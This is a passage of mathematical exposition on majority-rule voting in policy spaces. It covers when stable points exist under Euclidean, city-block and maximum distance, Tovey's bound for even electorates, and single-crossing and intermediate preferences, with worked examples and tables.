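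What replaces exact pairing is a limit on imbalance. From a result in Duggan (2018) on even numbers of voters, one gets the following rule for Euclidean voters in a plane. Take any wedge narrower than a half-plane with its tip at an unbeaten point. The number of ideal points in the wedge can exceed the number in the opposite wedge by at most the number of voters who stand at the tip. With one voter at (1,1), the wedge that opens up and to the right contains B and C, the opposite wedge contains A, and the difference of one is just allowed. If nobody stands at the tip, the two numbers must be equal, and exact pairing comes back. (From three dimensions on, the rule needs a correction term, which Duggan found missing from a 1983 result by Norman Schofield.)

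### Electorates too large to count

For a country with millions of voters, theorists often replace the list of ideal points with a continuous distribution and count shares of the electorate instead of voters. A stable point still requires exact symmetry in this model, as it does in a small committee.

McKelvey and colleagues proved that if the share of voters located at a point is zero, the point is unbeaten exactly when every cone with its tip there contains the same share of voters as the opposite cone. In a plane, the cones are wedges, and turning a line through the point again shows why the shares match. If every line through the point has half of the voters on each side, then as the line turns through some angle, its two ends must sweep across equal shares of voters. McKelvey and colleagues state the theorem in terms of the directions in which voters want to move, so it also covers many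 non-Euclidean preferences.

They call this weak symmetry. Davis, DeGroot and Hinich had used a stronger kind, under which the distribution looks the same after a half-turn around the point. The bell-shaped bivariate normal distribution has that property. The stronger symmetry is sufficient for a total median but not necessary, since extremists in one wedge can balance moderates in the opposite wedge.

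The proof needs one repair when there are infinitely many voters, because there may be no voter closest to the line. McKelvey and colleagues repeat an example by Judith Sloss in which voter k has the ideal point (0, 1/k), for k = 1, 2, 3, and so on. Every voter would like to move up from the origin, but any upward step is too long for all but finitely many of them, so no alternative defeats the origin. The problem comes from counting infinitely many voters one by one. If the electorate instead has a finite total weight, as it does when votes are shares of one, a short enough step is too long for only a negligible share of voters, and the criterion holds again.

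For two dimensions, Merrill and Grofman describe the same condition using the density of voters in each direction from a point. They show that the point is a total median exactly when the density in every direction equals the density in the opposite direction, and they call this a knife-edge result that is very unlikely to hold. The condition is easy to check because only the coordinate-wise median can be a total median.

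They write the density as a sum of waves around the circle. A wave with an even number of humps has humps opposite humps and doesn't prevent a total median. But if the sum includes any wave with an odd number of humps, where each hump is opposite a trough, there is no total median.

The same formula shows how large a majority each wave can produce for leaving the point. If the density is 1/(2π) plus a wave with n humps and height b, where n is odd, the share of voters who favour a small move differs from one half by at most 2b/n. A density cannot be negative, so b is at most 1/(2π), or about 0.16. A one-humped wave can therefore produce a majority of up to 82%, a three-humped wave up to 61%, and a seven-humped wave up to 55%. All of these waves destroy the equilibrium, but an electorate with many small clusters around a centre is much closer to balance than one that leans to one side.

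The theorem assumes that no positive share of the electorate is located exactly at the point. Here too, a cluster of voters there can make up for missing symmetry. McKelvey and colleagues illustrate this with voters spread evenly over a disc. Consider a point one tenth of the way from the centre to the edge. The line through it perpendicular to the radius divides the disc into parts with 56.4% and 43.6% of the voters, so the point loses. Extra voters exactly at the point, equal in number to 12.7% of the original electorate, or about 11% of the enlarged one, would make up the difference. If many voters settle on one position, such as a party's published programme, stability is therefore more plausible than the exact symmetry condition suggests.

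Symmetric ideal points also do not guarantee a stable outcome unless voters measure distance in the same way. Potthoff (2022), in *Radial Symmetry Does Not Preclude Condorcet Cycles*, considers infinite electorates whose ideal points are symmetric around a centre, a condition he thinks is rarely if ever met exactly in practice. Majority cycles can still occur if some voters give more weight to one issue than others do. For example, suppose two voters have ideal points at (1,1) and (−1,−1), and the second gives four times as much weight to squared differences on the first issue. At the origin, the first wants to move in the direction (1,1) and the second in the direction (−4,−1). These directions are not opposite, so both voters prefer some other points to the origin, such as (−0.1, 0.2).

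Merrill and Grofman contrast this with a model in which the group chooses only a direction of change from a fixed starting point, and voters favour the direction closest to their own. An unbeaten direction requires only an inequality: for every direction within 90 degrees of it, at least half of the voters must be on that side of the starting point. A lopsided electorate, which prevents a total median, makes such a direction easier to find. An unbeaten direction can therefore exist even when there is no stable point.

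### Even numbers of voters

With an even number of voters in a plane, a point needs only to tie its rivals to be stable. Stability is therefore easier to achieve than with an odd number, and considerably easier in a small group.

Four voters always have an unbeaten point. If one voter's ideal point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, it is unbeaten, because any line through it has at most two of the other three on either side. If the four ideal points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, the point where the diagonals cross is unbeaten, because each diagonal joins a pair of opposite voters. If all four are on one line, any point between the two middle voters is unbeaten by Black's theorem.

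So adding a fourth voter to A, B and C always produces a stable point, but its location depends heavily on where the fourth voter is. A fourth voter at (1,1) makes (1,1) unbeaten. One at (3,3) forms a quadrilateral with the others, and the point where its diagonals cross, (2.5, 2.5), is unbeaten. One at (−1,−1) puts A inside the triangle formed by the others and makes (0,0) unbeaten.

None of these points is a Condorcet winner. At (2.5, 2.5), for example, the voters at A and B prefer (2.5, 2.4) and the other two do not, so the vote is tied. The same happens whenever an even number of voters have ideal points in general position, meaning that no three are on one line and no three lines through pairs of them meet in one point away from the voters. A line through the unbeaten point that misses the other ideal points has exactly half of all voters on one side, and they can force a tie by proposing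 a small step in their direction. With an even number of voters, a point can therefore be unbeaten, but it can win every vote only if the ideal points are not in general position.

When the number of voters is even and at least six, some arrangements have an unbeaten point that survives slight shifts in the voters' positions, and others have none even after such shifts. Tovey (2010), in *The Probability of Majority Rule Instability in the 2D Euclidean Model*, shows this with regular polygons. In his stable group of six, five voters are at the corners of a regular pentagon and one is at the centre. Any line through the centre has at most three voters, half the group, on either side. As the line turns, its two ends pass over voters alternately, every 36 degrees. Slightly shifting any voter changes these intervals but not the alternation, so the stable point moves with the central voter.

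Tovey gives a regular polygon with an even number of corners and no voter at the centre as an example of an unstable group, but this is wrong as stated. In a regular hexagon, the centre lies midway between each pair of opposite corners, so no rival can get more than three of the six votes, and the centre is unbeaten. But some groups remain unstable after small shifts, and moving one corner of the hexagon slightly off its diagonal produces one.

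With six voters at (2,0), (1,2), (−1,2), (−2,0), (−1,−2) and (1,−2), the three long diagonals of the hexagon meet at the origin, which is unbeaten. If the voter at (2,0) moves to (2,0.5), the diagonal from there to (−2,0) passes 0.25 above the origin, and the three diagonals enclose a small triangle instead of meeting. The same rival as before, (−0.02, 0.1), beats the origin, this time by four to two. No corner is unbeaten either, because the other five voters all lie on one side of some line through it. The three diagonals still do not meet at one point after any further shift that is small enough, so this instability persists under small shifts, as the stability of the pentagon does.

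### How fast the exception disappears

How often does a random group of even size have an unbeaten point? Tovey answered this with a bound that does not depend on where the voters come from, provided that they are independent draws from one distribution and that no line has a positive probability. For 2m voters, the probability is at most

2 · m! / m^m.

For m of three or more, an unbeaten point is, with probability one, some voter's ideal point. Otherwise the voters would have to form pairs such that the line through each pair's ideal points passes through the unbeaten point, and three or more lines through pairs of random points meet in one point with probability zero. With four voters there are only two such lines, so they can cross at a stable point that is no voter's ideal point. For m of three or more, it is therefore enough to bound the probability that a particular voter v has an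 unbeaten ideal point and add up over all 2m voters.

A vertical line through v must split the other 2m − 1 voters m to m − 1, since otherwise more than half of all the voters would be on one side. So v must be one of the two middle voters from left to right, which by symmetry has probability 2/(2m), or 1/m.

Suppose m voters are on the right and m − 1 on the left, and colour the half of the line above v white and the half below it black. As the line turns clockwise around v by 180 degrees, the white half sweeps over the voters on the right and the black half over those on the left. Each time the white half passes a voter, that voter moves from the larger side to the smaller, and the two sides swap sizes. If the white half passes a second voter before the black half passes one, one side has m + 1 voters, a majority of the 2m. Two black crossings in a row would give the other side m + 1 voters.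 The crossings must therefore alternate, starting and ending with white.

With the m − 1 voters on the left held fixed, the line's positions as its black half passes them divide the right half-plane into m sectors. The crossings alternate only if each sector contains exactly one of the m voters on the right. If a voter on the right falls into the sectors with probabilities p₁, ..., pₘ, the chance that each sector contains exactly one is m! · p₁ · ... · pₘ. The probabilities sum to 1, so their product is largest when they all equal 1/m, and the chance is at most m!/m^m. Multiplying by 1/m and then by the number of voters, 2m, gives the bound.

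The table gives the bound for several group sizes, along with the exact values for the small groups and for odd numbers.

| Number of voters | Probability of an unbeaten point |
|---|---|
| 2 or 4 | 1 |
| any odd number from 3 up | 0 |
| 6 | at most 44.4% |
| 8 | at most 18.8% |
| 10 | at most 7.7% |
| 12 | at most 3.1% |
| 20 | at most 0.07% |

For 12 voters, Tovey's text gives approximately 2%, but the formula gives 2 · 720/46,656, which is 3.1%. Each additional pair of voters divides the bound by a factor that approaches e, about 2.72, so for 100 voters it is below 10⁻²⁰. Tovey also concludes that if a group keeps growing by two random voters at a time, then with probability 1 there is some size after which it never again has an unbeaten point.

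The bound is fairly close for small groups. If v is exactly at the centre of a distribution that is the same in every direction, each other voter is equally likely to be on either end of the turning line, and the chance that they alternate is 1/4^(m−1). With six voters this chance is 6.3%, compared with the proof's upper bound of 7.4% for a single voter. With twelve it is 0.10%, compared with 0.26%.

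The result assumes that voters' ideal points do not bunch at the same positions. If respondents place themselves on two seven-point scales, only 49 positions are possible, so with more than 49 respondents some must share one. Such an electorate can have enough voters at a central position that no other position beats it, and neither the zero for odd numbers of voters nor Tovey's bound for even numbers applies to it.

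## City-block and maximum distance: why a stable point always exists in two dimensions

In two dimensions, Euclidean voters have a stable point only if their ideal points balance around it, and a slight shift in one ideal point can destroy the balance. Voters who use city-block distance always have a stable point, wherever their ideal points are. Rae and Taylor published this result as part of a broader claim in *Decision Rules and Policy Outcomes* (1971), and Wendell and Thorson reached the two-issue result independently in *Some Generalizations of Social Decisions under Majority Rule* (1974).

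### The coordinate-wise median

**Theorem.** If voters in the plane rank options by city-block distance, the coordinate-wise median of their ideal points is unbeaten under open choice.

Let m be the coordinate-wise median and y a rival that differs from m by u on the first issue and by v on the second. Suppose u is at least as large as v (otherwise exchange the issues) and y lies to the right of m. A voter whose ideal point is at or to the left of m on the first issue is u farther from y than from m on that issue. On the second issue, y is at most v closer to that voter than m is. Since v is no larger than u, the voter does not prefer y. At least half of the voters are at or to the left of m, so at most half prefer y, and y does not beat m.

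*Condorcet-Winning Sets and Peer Selection in Planar Metric Elections* (De Azevedo and Hennebelle, 2026) gives the same argument geometrically. The voters who prefer any given rival to m all lie strictly on one side of a vertical or horizontal line through m, and no such side holds more than half of the voters.

For A = (0,0), B = (4,1) and C = (1,4), the stable point is therefore (1,1). B is already level with (1,1) on the second issue, so any change on that issue adds its full amount to B's distance. This means B accepts a small move from (1,1) only if it goes further to the right than it goes up or down, which is true of a quarter of all directions. C accepts only small moves that go further up than they go left or right, another quarter. A accepts every small move that lowers the sum of the two positions, which is half of all directions. These three sets fill the circle of directions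 without overlapping, so no two voters accept the same small move.

A Euclidean voter who is not already at their ideal point accepts half of all directions. Three halves cannot fit around a circle without overlapping, so at least two of three such voters agree on some directions. Here, B and C agree on moves up and to the right. A move from (1,1) to (1.1,1.1) is 0.1 closer to B's ideal point on the first issue and 0.1 further away on the second. Under Euclidean distance, the change on the second issue adds less than 0.002 to B's total distance, so B still gains. Under city-block distance it adds 0.1, which cancels the gain. Humphreys and Laver (2009), in *Spatial Models, Cognitive Metrics, and Majority Rule Equilibria*, trace the difference to the corners in the city-block contours of equal distance. These corners make a voter at the median on one issue much harder to please with a compromise.

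Small changes in voters' positions also do not eliminate the stable point. If one voter moves on an issue, the median on that issue moves by no more than the same amount. In the five-voter example from the Euclidean case, moving the voter at (2,0) to (2,0.5) left the group without a stable point. Under city-block distance, the origin remains unbeaten after the move because the median on each issue is still 0.

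When the number of voters is odd, no other point can be stable because, as with Euclidean voters, an unbeaten point must be at the median on each issue. With an even number, there may be a rectangle of stable points. For example, adding a fourth voter at (3,3) to A, B and C gives the positions 0, 1, 3 and 4 on each issue, and every point of the square with opposite corners at (1,1) and (3,3) is unbeaten.

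### Ties on the diagonals

With an odd number of voters, the coordinate-wise median beats every rival that differs from it by unequal amounts on the two issues. On the issue with the larger difference, a majority of voters have ideal positions at the median or on the side away from the rival. These voters would lose more on that issue than they could gain on the other. The median can tie only with rivals on the two diagonals through it. For example, A prefers (1,1) to (1.5,1.5), while B and C are 3 away from both. One voter out of three is not a majority, so (1,1) is unbeaten but not a Condorcet winner.

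The median also wins these contests if indifferent voters are not counted. For example, if a rival is higher than the median by the same amount on both issues, only voters strictly above the median on both can prefer the rival, and every voter at or below the median on both prefers the median.

With an odd number of voters, those strictly above the median on the first issue are a minority, and those at or below it on the second are a majority. Removing the voters who belong to both groups takes the same number from each, so the second group remains larger. It now contains only voters at or below the median on both issues, and the first contains only the rival's potential supporters, who are strictly above the median on both. The median therefore always gets more votes than its rival, regardless of how indifferent voters are counted.

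### Maximum distance and other parallelograms

For any two differences a and b,

max(|a|, |b|) = ½ · (|a + b| + |a − b|).

A voter who ranks options by maximum distance therefore ranks them by city-block distance on two new issues, the sum and the difference of the original positions. This change of issues rotates the plane by 45 degrees. The theorem applies to the new issues, so the point with the median sum and the median difference is unbeaten.

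For A, B and C this point is (2.5,2.5), the same outcome as when they voted separately on the total and the difference of two budgets. The table shows each voter's distance from this point and from (1,1).

| Distance | A, B, C to (1,1) | A, B, C to (2.5,2.5) | Unbeaten point |
|---|---|---|---|
| City-block | 2, 3, 3 | 5, 3, 3 | (1,1) |
| Maximum | 1, 3, 3 | 2.5, 1.5, 1.5 | (2.5,2.5) |
| Euclidean | 1.41, 3, 3 | 3.54, 2.12, 2.12 | none |

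Under maximum distance, (2.5,2.5) beats (1,1) with the votes of B and C. It also does so under Euclidean distance, but there it loses to (2.5,2.4), which A and B prefer. Under maximum distance nobody prefers (2.5,2.4), because A and B are equally far from both points and C is farther from (2.5,2.4).

The points at a given city-block distance from a voter form a square rotated 45 degrees, and the points at a given maximum distance form a square with sides parallel to the axes. The same proof works for any distance whose contours are parallelograms, provided that all voters share it, because a change of coordinates turns any parallelogram into a square. For example, suppose the two issues are budgets, and each voter adds the deviation from their ideal first budget to the deviation from their ideal total spending. The median ideal first budget is 1 and the median ideal total is 5, so the stable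 point is (1,4), which is C's ideal point.

If all voters give the first issue double weight, the medians under city-block distance do not change and (1,1) remains stable. Under maximum distance, the same weighting moves the stable point from (2.5,2.5) to (1.5,3). So the stable outcome for three voters with fixed ideal points can depend on how they measure distance.

### Why no other shape works

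Suppose that all voters measure distance with the same norm, meaning a distance whose contours are scaled copies of one convex shape that is symmetric about its centre. If the shape is not a parallelogram, we can prove by counting angles that some group of three voters has no unbeaten point.

The directions a voter accepts from a given point depend on the voter's contour through that point. If the contour is smooth there, the voter accepts half of all directions, or 180 degrees. If it has a corner there, the voter accepts 180 degrees minus the angle by which the contour turns. A city-block contour turns by 90 degrees at each corner, so the voter accepts 90 degrees there, as B and C did at (1,1).

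If the point is unbeaten and is no voter's ideal point, the ranges of directions that the three voters accept cannot overlap. Their angles add up to at most 360 degrees, so the turns in the three voters' contours at that point must add up to at least 180 degrees. A contour turns through 360 degrees in total, and its corners come in opposite pairs with equal turns, so the turns at one corner from each pair add up to at most 180 degrees.

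The three voters can be placed so that no side of their triangle is parallel to a line from the contour's centre to one of its corners. No point then lies at the same corner, or at opposite corners, of two voters' contours. A point can lie at corners of all three contours only if three particular lines, one through each ideal point, meet, and the placement can avoid that too. At most two voters' contours then have a corner at the point, and these two corners must account for the whole 180 degrees. Together with their opposite corners they account for all 360 degrees, so the rest of the contour is straight and the shape is a parallelogram.

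That leaves the ideal points themselves. At one voter's ideal point, each of the other two accepts half of all directions if neither of their contours has a corner there. These halves overlap unless they are exactly opposite. For any contour shape, some triangles meet the other conditions and also avoid exactly opposite halves at all three ideal points. Three voters whose ideal points form such a triangle have no unbeaten point.

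Regular hexagonal contours come closer than circular ones to guaranteeing a stable point. A hexagon's boundary turns by 60 degrees at each corner, so a stable point that is no voter's ideal point would have to lie at a corner of all three voters' contours, which happens only by exact coincidence. Only parallelogram contours therefore guarantee a stable point for every group of voters in the plane. Particular groups can still have stable points under other distances, as the Euclidean case showed.

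Durier (1989), in *Continuous Location Theory Under Majority Rule*, proved that for a finite number of voters in the plane, a majority-stable point also minimises the voters' total distance. Under city-block distance this is easy to check, since the median on each issue minimises the sum of the differences on that issue. However, a point that minimises total distance need not be stable. For A, B and C, the point that minimises total Euclidean distance is about (1.63, 1.63), but a majority prefers some other point to it, as is true of every point in that plane.

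### Three or more issues

Rae and Taylor claimed that an odd number of voters with city-block preferences has a unique stable point whatever the number of issues. Kats and Nitzan (1977), in *More on Decision Rules and Policy Outcomes*, showed that this is true for one or two issues and false for three or more. With two issues, a voter who loses the full amount of the larger change on one issue can gain at most the smaller change on the other. With three issues, a voter who loses on one can gain on the other two, and two small gains can outweigh one larger loss.

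Humphreys and Laver give an example with five voters, two of whom share an ideal point. The median on every issue is 0.

| Ideal point | Distance to (0,0,0) | Distance to (1,1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0) | 2 | 1 |
| (1,0,1) | 2 | 1 |
| (0,1,1) | 2 | 1 |
| (−1,−1,−1) | 3 | 6 |
| (−1,−1,−1) | 3 | 6 |

The option (1,1,1) beats the coordinate-wise median, (0,0,0), by three to two, and no other point can be stable. Majority votes can then return the group to the median one issue at a time. The option (0,1,1) beats (1,1,1), (0,0,1) beats (0,1,1), and (0,0,0) beats (0,0,1), each by three to two, so the four options form a cycle.

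McKelvey and Wendell (1976), in *Voting Equilibria in Multidimensional Choice Spaces*, had already studied conditions for stability with many issues. Humphreys and Laver found a necessary and sufficient condition for stability when voters use city-block distance. They assume an odd number of voters, with only one at the median on each issue.

With the coordinate-wise median at the origin, the median planes cut the space into *orthants*, which are the four quadrants for two issues and the eight octants for three. All voters strictly inside an orthant react alike to a small move. For a given direction, the voters in half of the orthants oppose the move. Humphreys and Laver call these orthants, with their boundaries, a *rugged halfspace*. They prove that the median is unbeaten exactly when every rugged halfspace contains more than half of the ideal points. With two issues, the only rugged halfspaces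 are the left, right, upper and lower halves of the plane. Each contains a majority by the definition of the median, so the condition always holds.

With three issues, the condition can be tested by choosing a direction, up or down, for each issue. For each of the eight possible choices, a majority of voters must be at the median or beyond it in the chosen direction on at least two of the three issues. In the example, the choice "down, down, down" fails because only the two voters at (−1,−1,−1) are at or below the median on at least two issues.

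The median must pass this test to be stable. If it fails for some choice, more than half of the voters are strictly on the opposite side on at least two issues. A small step toward that side, equal on all three issues, helps each of these voters on at least two issues and hurts them on at most one, so a majority prefers the new point to the median.

The condition is also sufficient. If a rival's largest change is at least as big as the other two together, the proof for two issues applies unchanged. Otherwise, any two of the changes add up to more than the third. By the test, a majority of voters are at the median, or on the side away from the rival, on at least two issues. These voters lose the full amount of the change on those two issues, which is more than they can gain on the third.

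With three voters and city-block distance, the coordinate-wise median is always stable, for any number of issues. On each issue, the median of the three positions lies between any two of them or coincides with one. The coordinate-wise median is therefore on a shortest city-block route between every two voters, so no point can be closer to both, and two voters are needed for a majority.

For larger groups, the chance of a stable point falls quickly. Humphreys and Laver drew 500 random groups for each combination of size and number of issues, with independent, normally distributed positions, and tested each median against 5,000 nearby rivals. These are the shares of groups whose median survived:

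| Voters | 2 issues | 3 issues | 4 issues | 5 issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 66% | 31% | 11% |
| 7 | 100% | 46% | 14% | 3% |
| 15 | 100% | 25% | 1% | 0% |

For five voters and three issues, the test gives an exact probability of 49/75, or 65.3%, that the median is unbeaten, which agrees with the simulation. On each issue, two voters are above the median and two are below. A step up on all three issues wins only if three voters are each above the median on two issues, which fills all six places above a median. Of the 1,000 equally likely ways to fill those places, 60 have this pattern, so the step wins with probability 6%. There are eight such diagonal directions, and after allowing for groups of voters in which more than one direction wins, the median loses in 34.7% of cases. The value is the same for any continuous distribution with independent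 issues, because only the order of the voters on each issue matters.

In practice, legislators' positions on different issues are rarely independent. When Humphreys and Laver set the correlation between positions on every pair of issues to 0.9, the chance of a stable point rose, because voters with correlated positions tend to fall into opposite orthants. The gain was small where stability had been rarest, such as from below 1% to above 5% with seven voters and six issues.

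Disciplined parties make a stable point more likely. Suppose a party has no majority but can form one with any other single party, as a party with 40 seats can against four parties with 15 each. That party is at the median on every issue where it does not take an extreme position. If eight parties, including one like this, take random positions, it is at the median with probability 75% on any one issue and 42% on three issues at once. When it is at the median on every issue, its ideal point is the coordinate-wise median, which is unbeaten if every rugged halfspace also contains at least one other party. Humphreys and Laver expect the real probabilities to be higher, since the largest party is less likely than others to take an extreme position.

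### Voters must share the same weights

With two issues, a stable point is guaranteed only if all voters weigh the issues in the same proportion. If they do not, only the coordinate-wise median can be stable, because the weights do not affect votes on a single issue. But the median may lose to an alternative that changes both issues.

Suppose that B counts the first issue double, while A and C count the issues equally. Then B and C both prefer (1.4,1.6) to (1,1). B's weighted distance falls from 6 to 5.8, because the gain of 0.4 on the first issue counts double and so outweighs the loss of 0.6 on the second. C's distance falls from 3 to 2.8, because C loses 0.4 on the first issue and gains 0.6 on the second. So (1,1) is no longer stable, and the group has no stable point.

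Let r be the weight a voter gives the first issue divided by the weight they give the second. B and C can agree on a move up and to the right whenever B's r is larger than C's. A and B can agree on a move down and to the right whenever B's r is larger than A's. A and C can agree on a move up and to the left whenever A's r is larger than C's. So (1,1) is stable only if B has the smallest r and C the largest. B, who is at the median on the second issue, must care relatively more about that issue than the others do, and C must care relatively more about the first.

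That is one of the six possible orders of the three ratios. With random ideal points, a single voter is at the median on both issues one time in three. The other two voters then lie in opposite quadrants and can agree on a trade unless their ratios are exactly equal. Multiplying the remaining 2/3 by 1/6, Humphreys and Laver find that three voters with random ideal points and random weights have a stable point in one case out of nine. Stable points are rarer with more issues. The two could construct a stable arrangement of five voters on three issues, but their simulations put the probability of one close to zero.

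*Faster Algorithms for Computing Plurality Points*, by de Berg, Gudmundsson and Mehr, gives an algorithm that determines whether a particular group has such a point when voters use city-block distance with individual weights. With two issues, its running time grows only in proportion to the number of voters.

Differing weights can also undo the stability of symmetric Euclidean electorates, as Potthoff found. But such electorates hardly ever occur, so the loss matters more under city-block distance, where a stable point is otherwise guaranteed for every group.

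### Distances close to city-block

Voters are unlikely to follow a distance formula exactly, so it matters what happens when their preferences only approximate one. City-block and Euclidean distance are both *Minkowski distances*. The Minkowski distance of order p is the p-th root of the sum of the absolute differences on the two issues, each raised to the power p. City-block distance has p = 1, Euclidean distance has p = 2, and maximum distance is the limit as p grows.

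For every p strictly between 1 and infinity, the contours are not parallelograms and a stable point is no longer guaranteed. Humphreys and Laver drew random groups of three voters in spaces of two, three and four dimensions and estimated the share of possible options that beat the coordinate-wise median. As p fell from 2 toward 1, that share fell toward zero. They conclude that the median is nearly stable when preferences are nearly city-block.

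The win set gets thinner, but it does not get shorter. For A, B and C, a rival (1+t, 1+t) is closer than (1,1) to both B and C whenever

(3 − t)ᵖ + tᵖ < 3ᵖ,

and this is true for every t between 0 and 3 as soon as p exceeds 1. With p = 1.01, every point on the diagonal between (1,1) and (4,4) still beats (1,1), including points far from A. Humphreys and Laver point this out with a similar example.

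The gains shrink as p approaches 1. Moving from (1,1) to (2.5,2.5) reduces the distance for B and C from 3 to 2.12 when p = 2, to 2.82 when p = 1.1, and to 2.98 when p = 1.01. Slightly different weights have the same effect. If B counts the first issue 2% more than the second, and A and C count both equally, (3.95,3.98) beats (1,1), but each supporter gains only about 0.03.

Near-stability therefore depends on something that stops voters from voting for tiny gains. They may not notice such gains, or the gains may not be worth the trouble of changing policy. Humphreys and Laver add that policies often come in whole units, such as dollars or numbers of launches, so a very thin win set may contain no available option. If none of this applies, a proposer who knows the preferences precisely can move the group a long way from the median in one vote.

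### A fixed ballot

The theorem also requires that every point in the plane be available as an option. On a line, restricting voters to a fixed list still leaves a stable option, the median voter's favourite on the list. In the plane, there may be no stable option if the list omits the coordinate-wise median.

De Azevedo and Hennebelle construct a cycle from three voters and three options. Under city-block distance the options are a = (1,0), b = (0,1) and c = (−0.5,−0.5), and these are the distances:

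| Voter | to a | to b | to c | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,0.25) | 1.25 | 2.75 | 3.25 | a, b, c |
| (−2,1.75) | 4.75 | 2.75 | 3.75 | b, c, a |
| (0.25,−2) | 2.75 | 3.25 | 2.25 | c, a, b |

Option a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two votes to one. If the coordinate-wise median, (0.25, 0.25), were also an option, it would beat a and b by two to one. Against c, one voter would support it and the other two would be indifferent. With the same voters, the cycle also arises under maximum distance if c is moved to (−1, −1). For every Minkowski distance between city-block and maximum, there is also a position of c that produces the cycle.

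Larger ballots can be less stable. With four voters and four options, each option can lose to another by three votes to one. A stable option is guaranteed to exist whenever the ballot includes the coordinate-wise median, for instance when it offers every combination of certain positions on the two issues and each voter's ideal point is among them.

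## Voters who differ in one respect, and options on trees and grids

Black's theorem requires the options to lie on a line. If voters are Euclidean and their ideal points lie on a line, majority voting has a stable point even when the options fill the whole plane.

### Ideal points on a line

**Theorem.** If an odd number of voters have Euclidean preferences and their ideal points all lie on one line in the plane, the median ideal point is a Condorcet winner.

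Let m be the median ideal point. Rivals on the line lose to m by Black's theorem. For a rival z off the line, let f be the point on the line closest to z. By Pythagoras's theorem, every voter is closer to f than to z. If f is m, everyone prefers m to z. Otherwise, a majority prefers m to f and therefore also to z.

If A moved from (0,0) to (3,2), A, B and C would all be on the line x + y = 5, with A in the middle, and (3,2) would beat every other point in the plane. If A stopped at (3,1.9) instead, the three ideal points would form a very flat triangle and no point would be stable. B and C would both prefer (3.04,1.94) to A's ideal point, although each would gain less than 0.002.

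With an even number of voters on the line, every point between the two middle ideal points is unbeaten.

### Ideal points on a curve

Voters who want more on one issue often want more on the other too. This puts the voters in a single order, but their positions need not lie on a straight line, and the order alone does not guarantee a winner.

De Donder and colleagues spread a large electorate evenly along a quarter circle from (0,−1) to (1,0). The voters are in the same order on both issues, and the middle voter's ideal point, about (0.71,−0.71), is the median on each, so only that point could be unbeaten. But no other voter's ideal point lies as far out in that direction, so every other voter would prefer a small enough step from it toward the centre of the circle. A step of 0.01 wins 87% of the votes, and a step of 0.0001 wins almost 99%. Any step shorter than about 0.15 wins a majority.

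The perpendicular bisector between two options can cross a straight line of voters only once, but it can cross an arc twice. Here the voters at both ends of the arc prefer the inward step, and only those near the middle oppose it.

De Donder and colleagues prove a more general version. Suppose voters differ in one number, voters with a higher number want more on each issue, and the rate at which voters would trade one issue for the other at the median voter's ideal point rises steadily with that number. Then a majority favours almost every small move from that ideal point that raises one issue and lowers the other, and in one direction everyone except the median voter favours the move.

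### Single-crossing preferences

A set of rankings is *single-crossing* if the voters can be lined up so that, for any two options a and b, everyone who prefers a is on one side and everyone who prefers b is on the other. The dividing point can differ from pair to pair. Economists use the condition in models of income tax. If a voter prefers a high tax rate to a low one because of the benefits it pays for, voters with lower incomes should prefer it too.

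**Theorem.** If an odd number of voters have single-crossing preferences, the median voter's ranking is the majority ranking.

Suppose the median voter prefers a to b. The supporters of a occupy one end of the row, so everybody between the median voter and that end also prefers a, and together with the median voter they form a majority. The same argument applies to every pair of options, so the majority always agrees with the median voter. Elkind and colleagues credit the result to Paul Rothstein, who published it in 1991. With an even number of voters, a beats b exactly when both middle voters prefer a.

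If voters have Euclidean preferences and their ideal points lie on a straight line, their preferences are single-crossing wherever the options are, because the perpendicular bisector between any two options crosses that line at most once. So the theorem also holds for any fixed ballot on which no voter is indifferent between two options, and the median voter's favourite option on the ballot wins.

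City-block voters on a straight line have no such guarantee for fixed ballots. The boundary between voters who prefer (0,0) and those who prefer (4,1) is bent, so a straight line can cross it three times. For example, voters at (1,3.5), (1.75,1.25), (2.1,0.2) and (3,−2.5) lie in that order on one line, and they prefer (0,0), (4,1), (0,0) and (4,1) respectively.

Preferences can be single-crossing without being single-peaked, and vice versa. The rankings a, b, c; c, a, b; and c, b, a are single-crossing in that order, and the majority ranking is the middle one, c, a, b. They are not single-peaked along any line, because each option is some voter's last choice. The rankings a, b, c, d; b, c, d, a; and c, b, a, d, where the majority ranking belonged to no voter, are single-peaked but not single-crossing in any order. Only the first voter prefers a to b, only the second prefers d to a, and only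 the third prefers c to b, so each would have to be at an end of the order, which is impossible for three voters.

The condition is restrictive when there are many options. From one voter to the next along the row, the ranking can change only if some pair of options switches order, and each pair switches at most once, so m options allow at most m(m−1)/2 + 1 different rankings. With twelve options the limit is 67, while 2,048 rankings are single-peaked on a given line.

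Voters who differ in only one number can also violate it. De Donder and colleagues analyse a model, common in work on how nations form, in which a group chooses the type of a public good and how much of it to buy. Voters differ only in the type they like best, and the less a voter likes the chosen type, the less that voter wants to spend on it. Suppose favourite types are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the group has chosen 0.5. Voters near the middle then want a larger budget than voters near either end, so the decisive voters on the budget are those at 0.25 and 0.75, not the median voter at 0.5.

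### Intermediate preferences

Grandmont's *Intermediate Preferences and the Majority Rule* (1978) extended the argument from a row of voters to a space of voter types. Each type is a point whose coordinates can be anything that determines preferences, such as income and age. The options can be anything. Preferences are *intermediate* if, whenever two types rank x and y the same way, every type on the segment between them does too.

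In Grandmont's setting, the types that prefer x to y form a half-space. When types have two coordinates, a straight line of indifferent types separates them from the types that prefer y. A Euclidean voter's type is their ideal point, and the separating line is the perpendicular bisector of the segment joining x and y.

**Theorem (Grandmont).** If one type m is a total median of the voters' types, the majority ranks the options as m does.

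For an odd number of voters, the proof for Euclidean distance also works here, with the line of indifferent types replacing the perpendicular bisector.

Grandmont's theorem covers many kinds of preferences, including any utility function that is a sum of features of the options weighted by the voter's type. But Demange (2012) points out in *Majority relation and median representative ordering* that types with two or more coordinates typically have no total median. The theorem is therefore most useful when voters differ in one number, because a set of numbers always has a median.

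### Indifference curves with a common tangent

Ideal points on a curve are harmless if the voters' indifference curves fit together in the right way. One of De Donder and colleagues' examples is a town that sets the levels x and y of two public services and pays for them with a tax of x + y. Voters differ only in how much they value services relative to the tax, a number θ. Let the utility be

θ · (2√x + ln y) − (x + y).

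A voter of type θ then likes (θ², θ) best. Three voters with θ equal to 1, 2 and 3 have ideal points (1,1), (4,2) and (9,3), which are not on a straight line.

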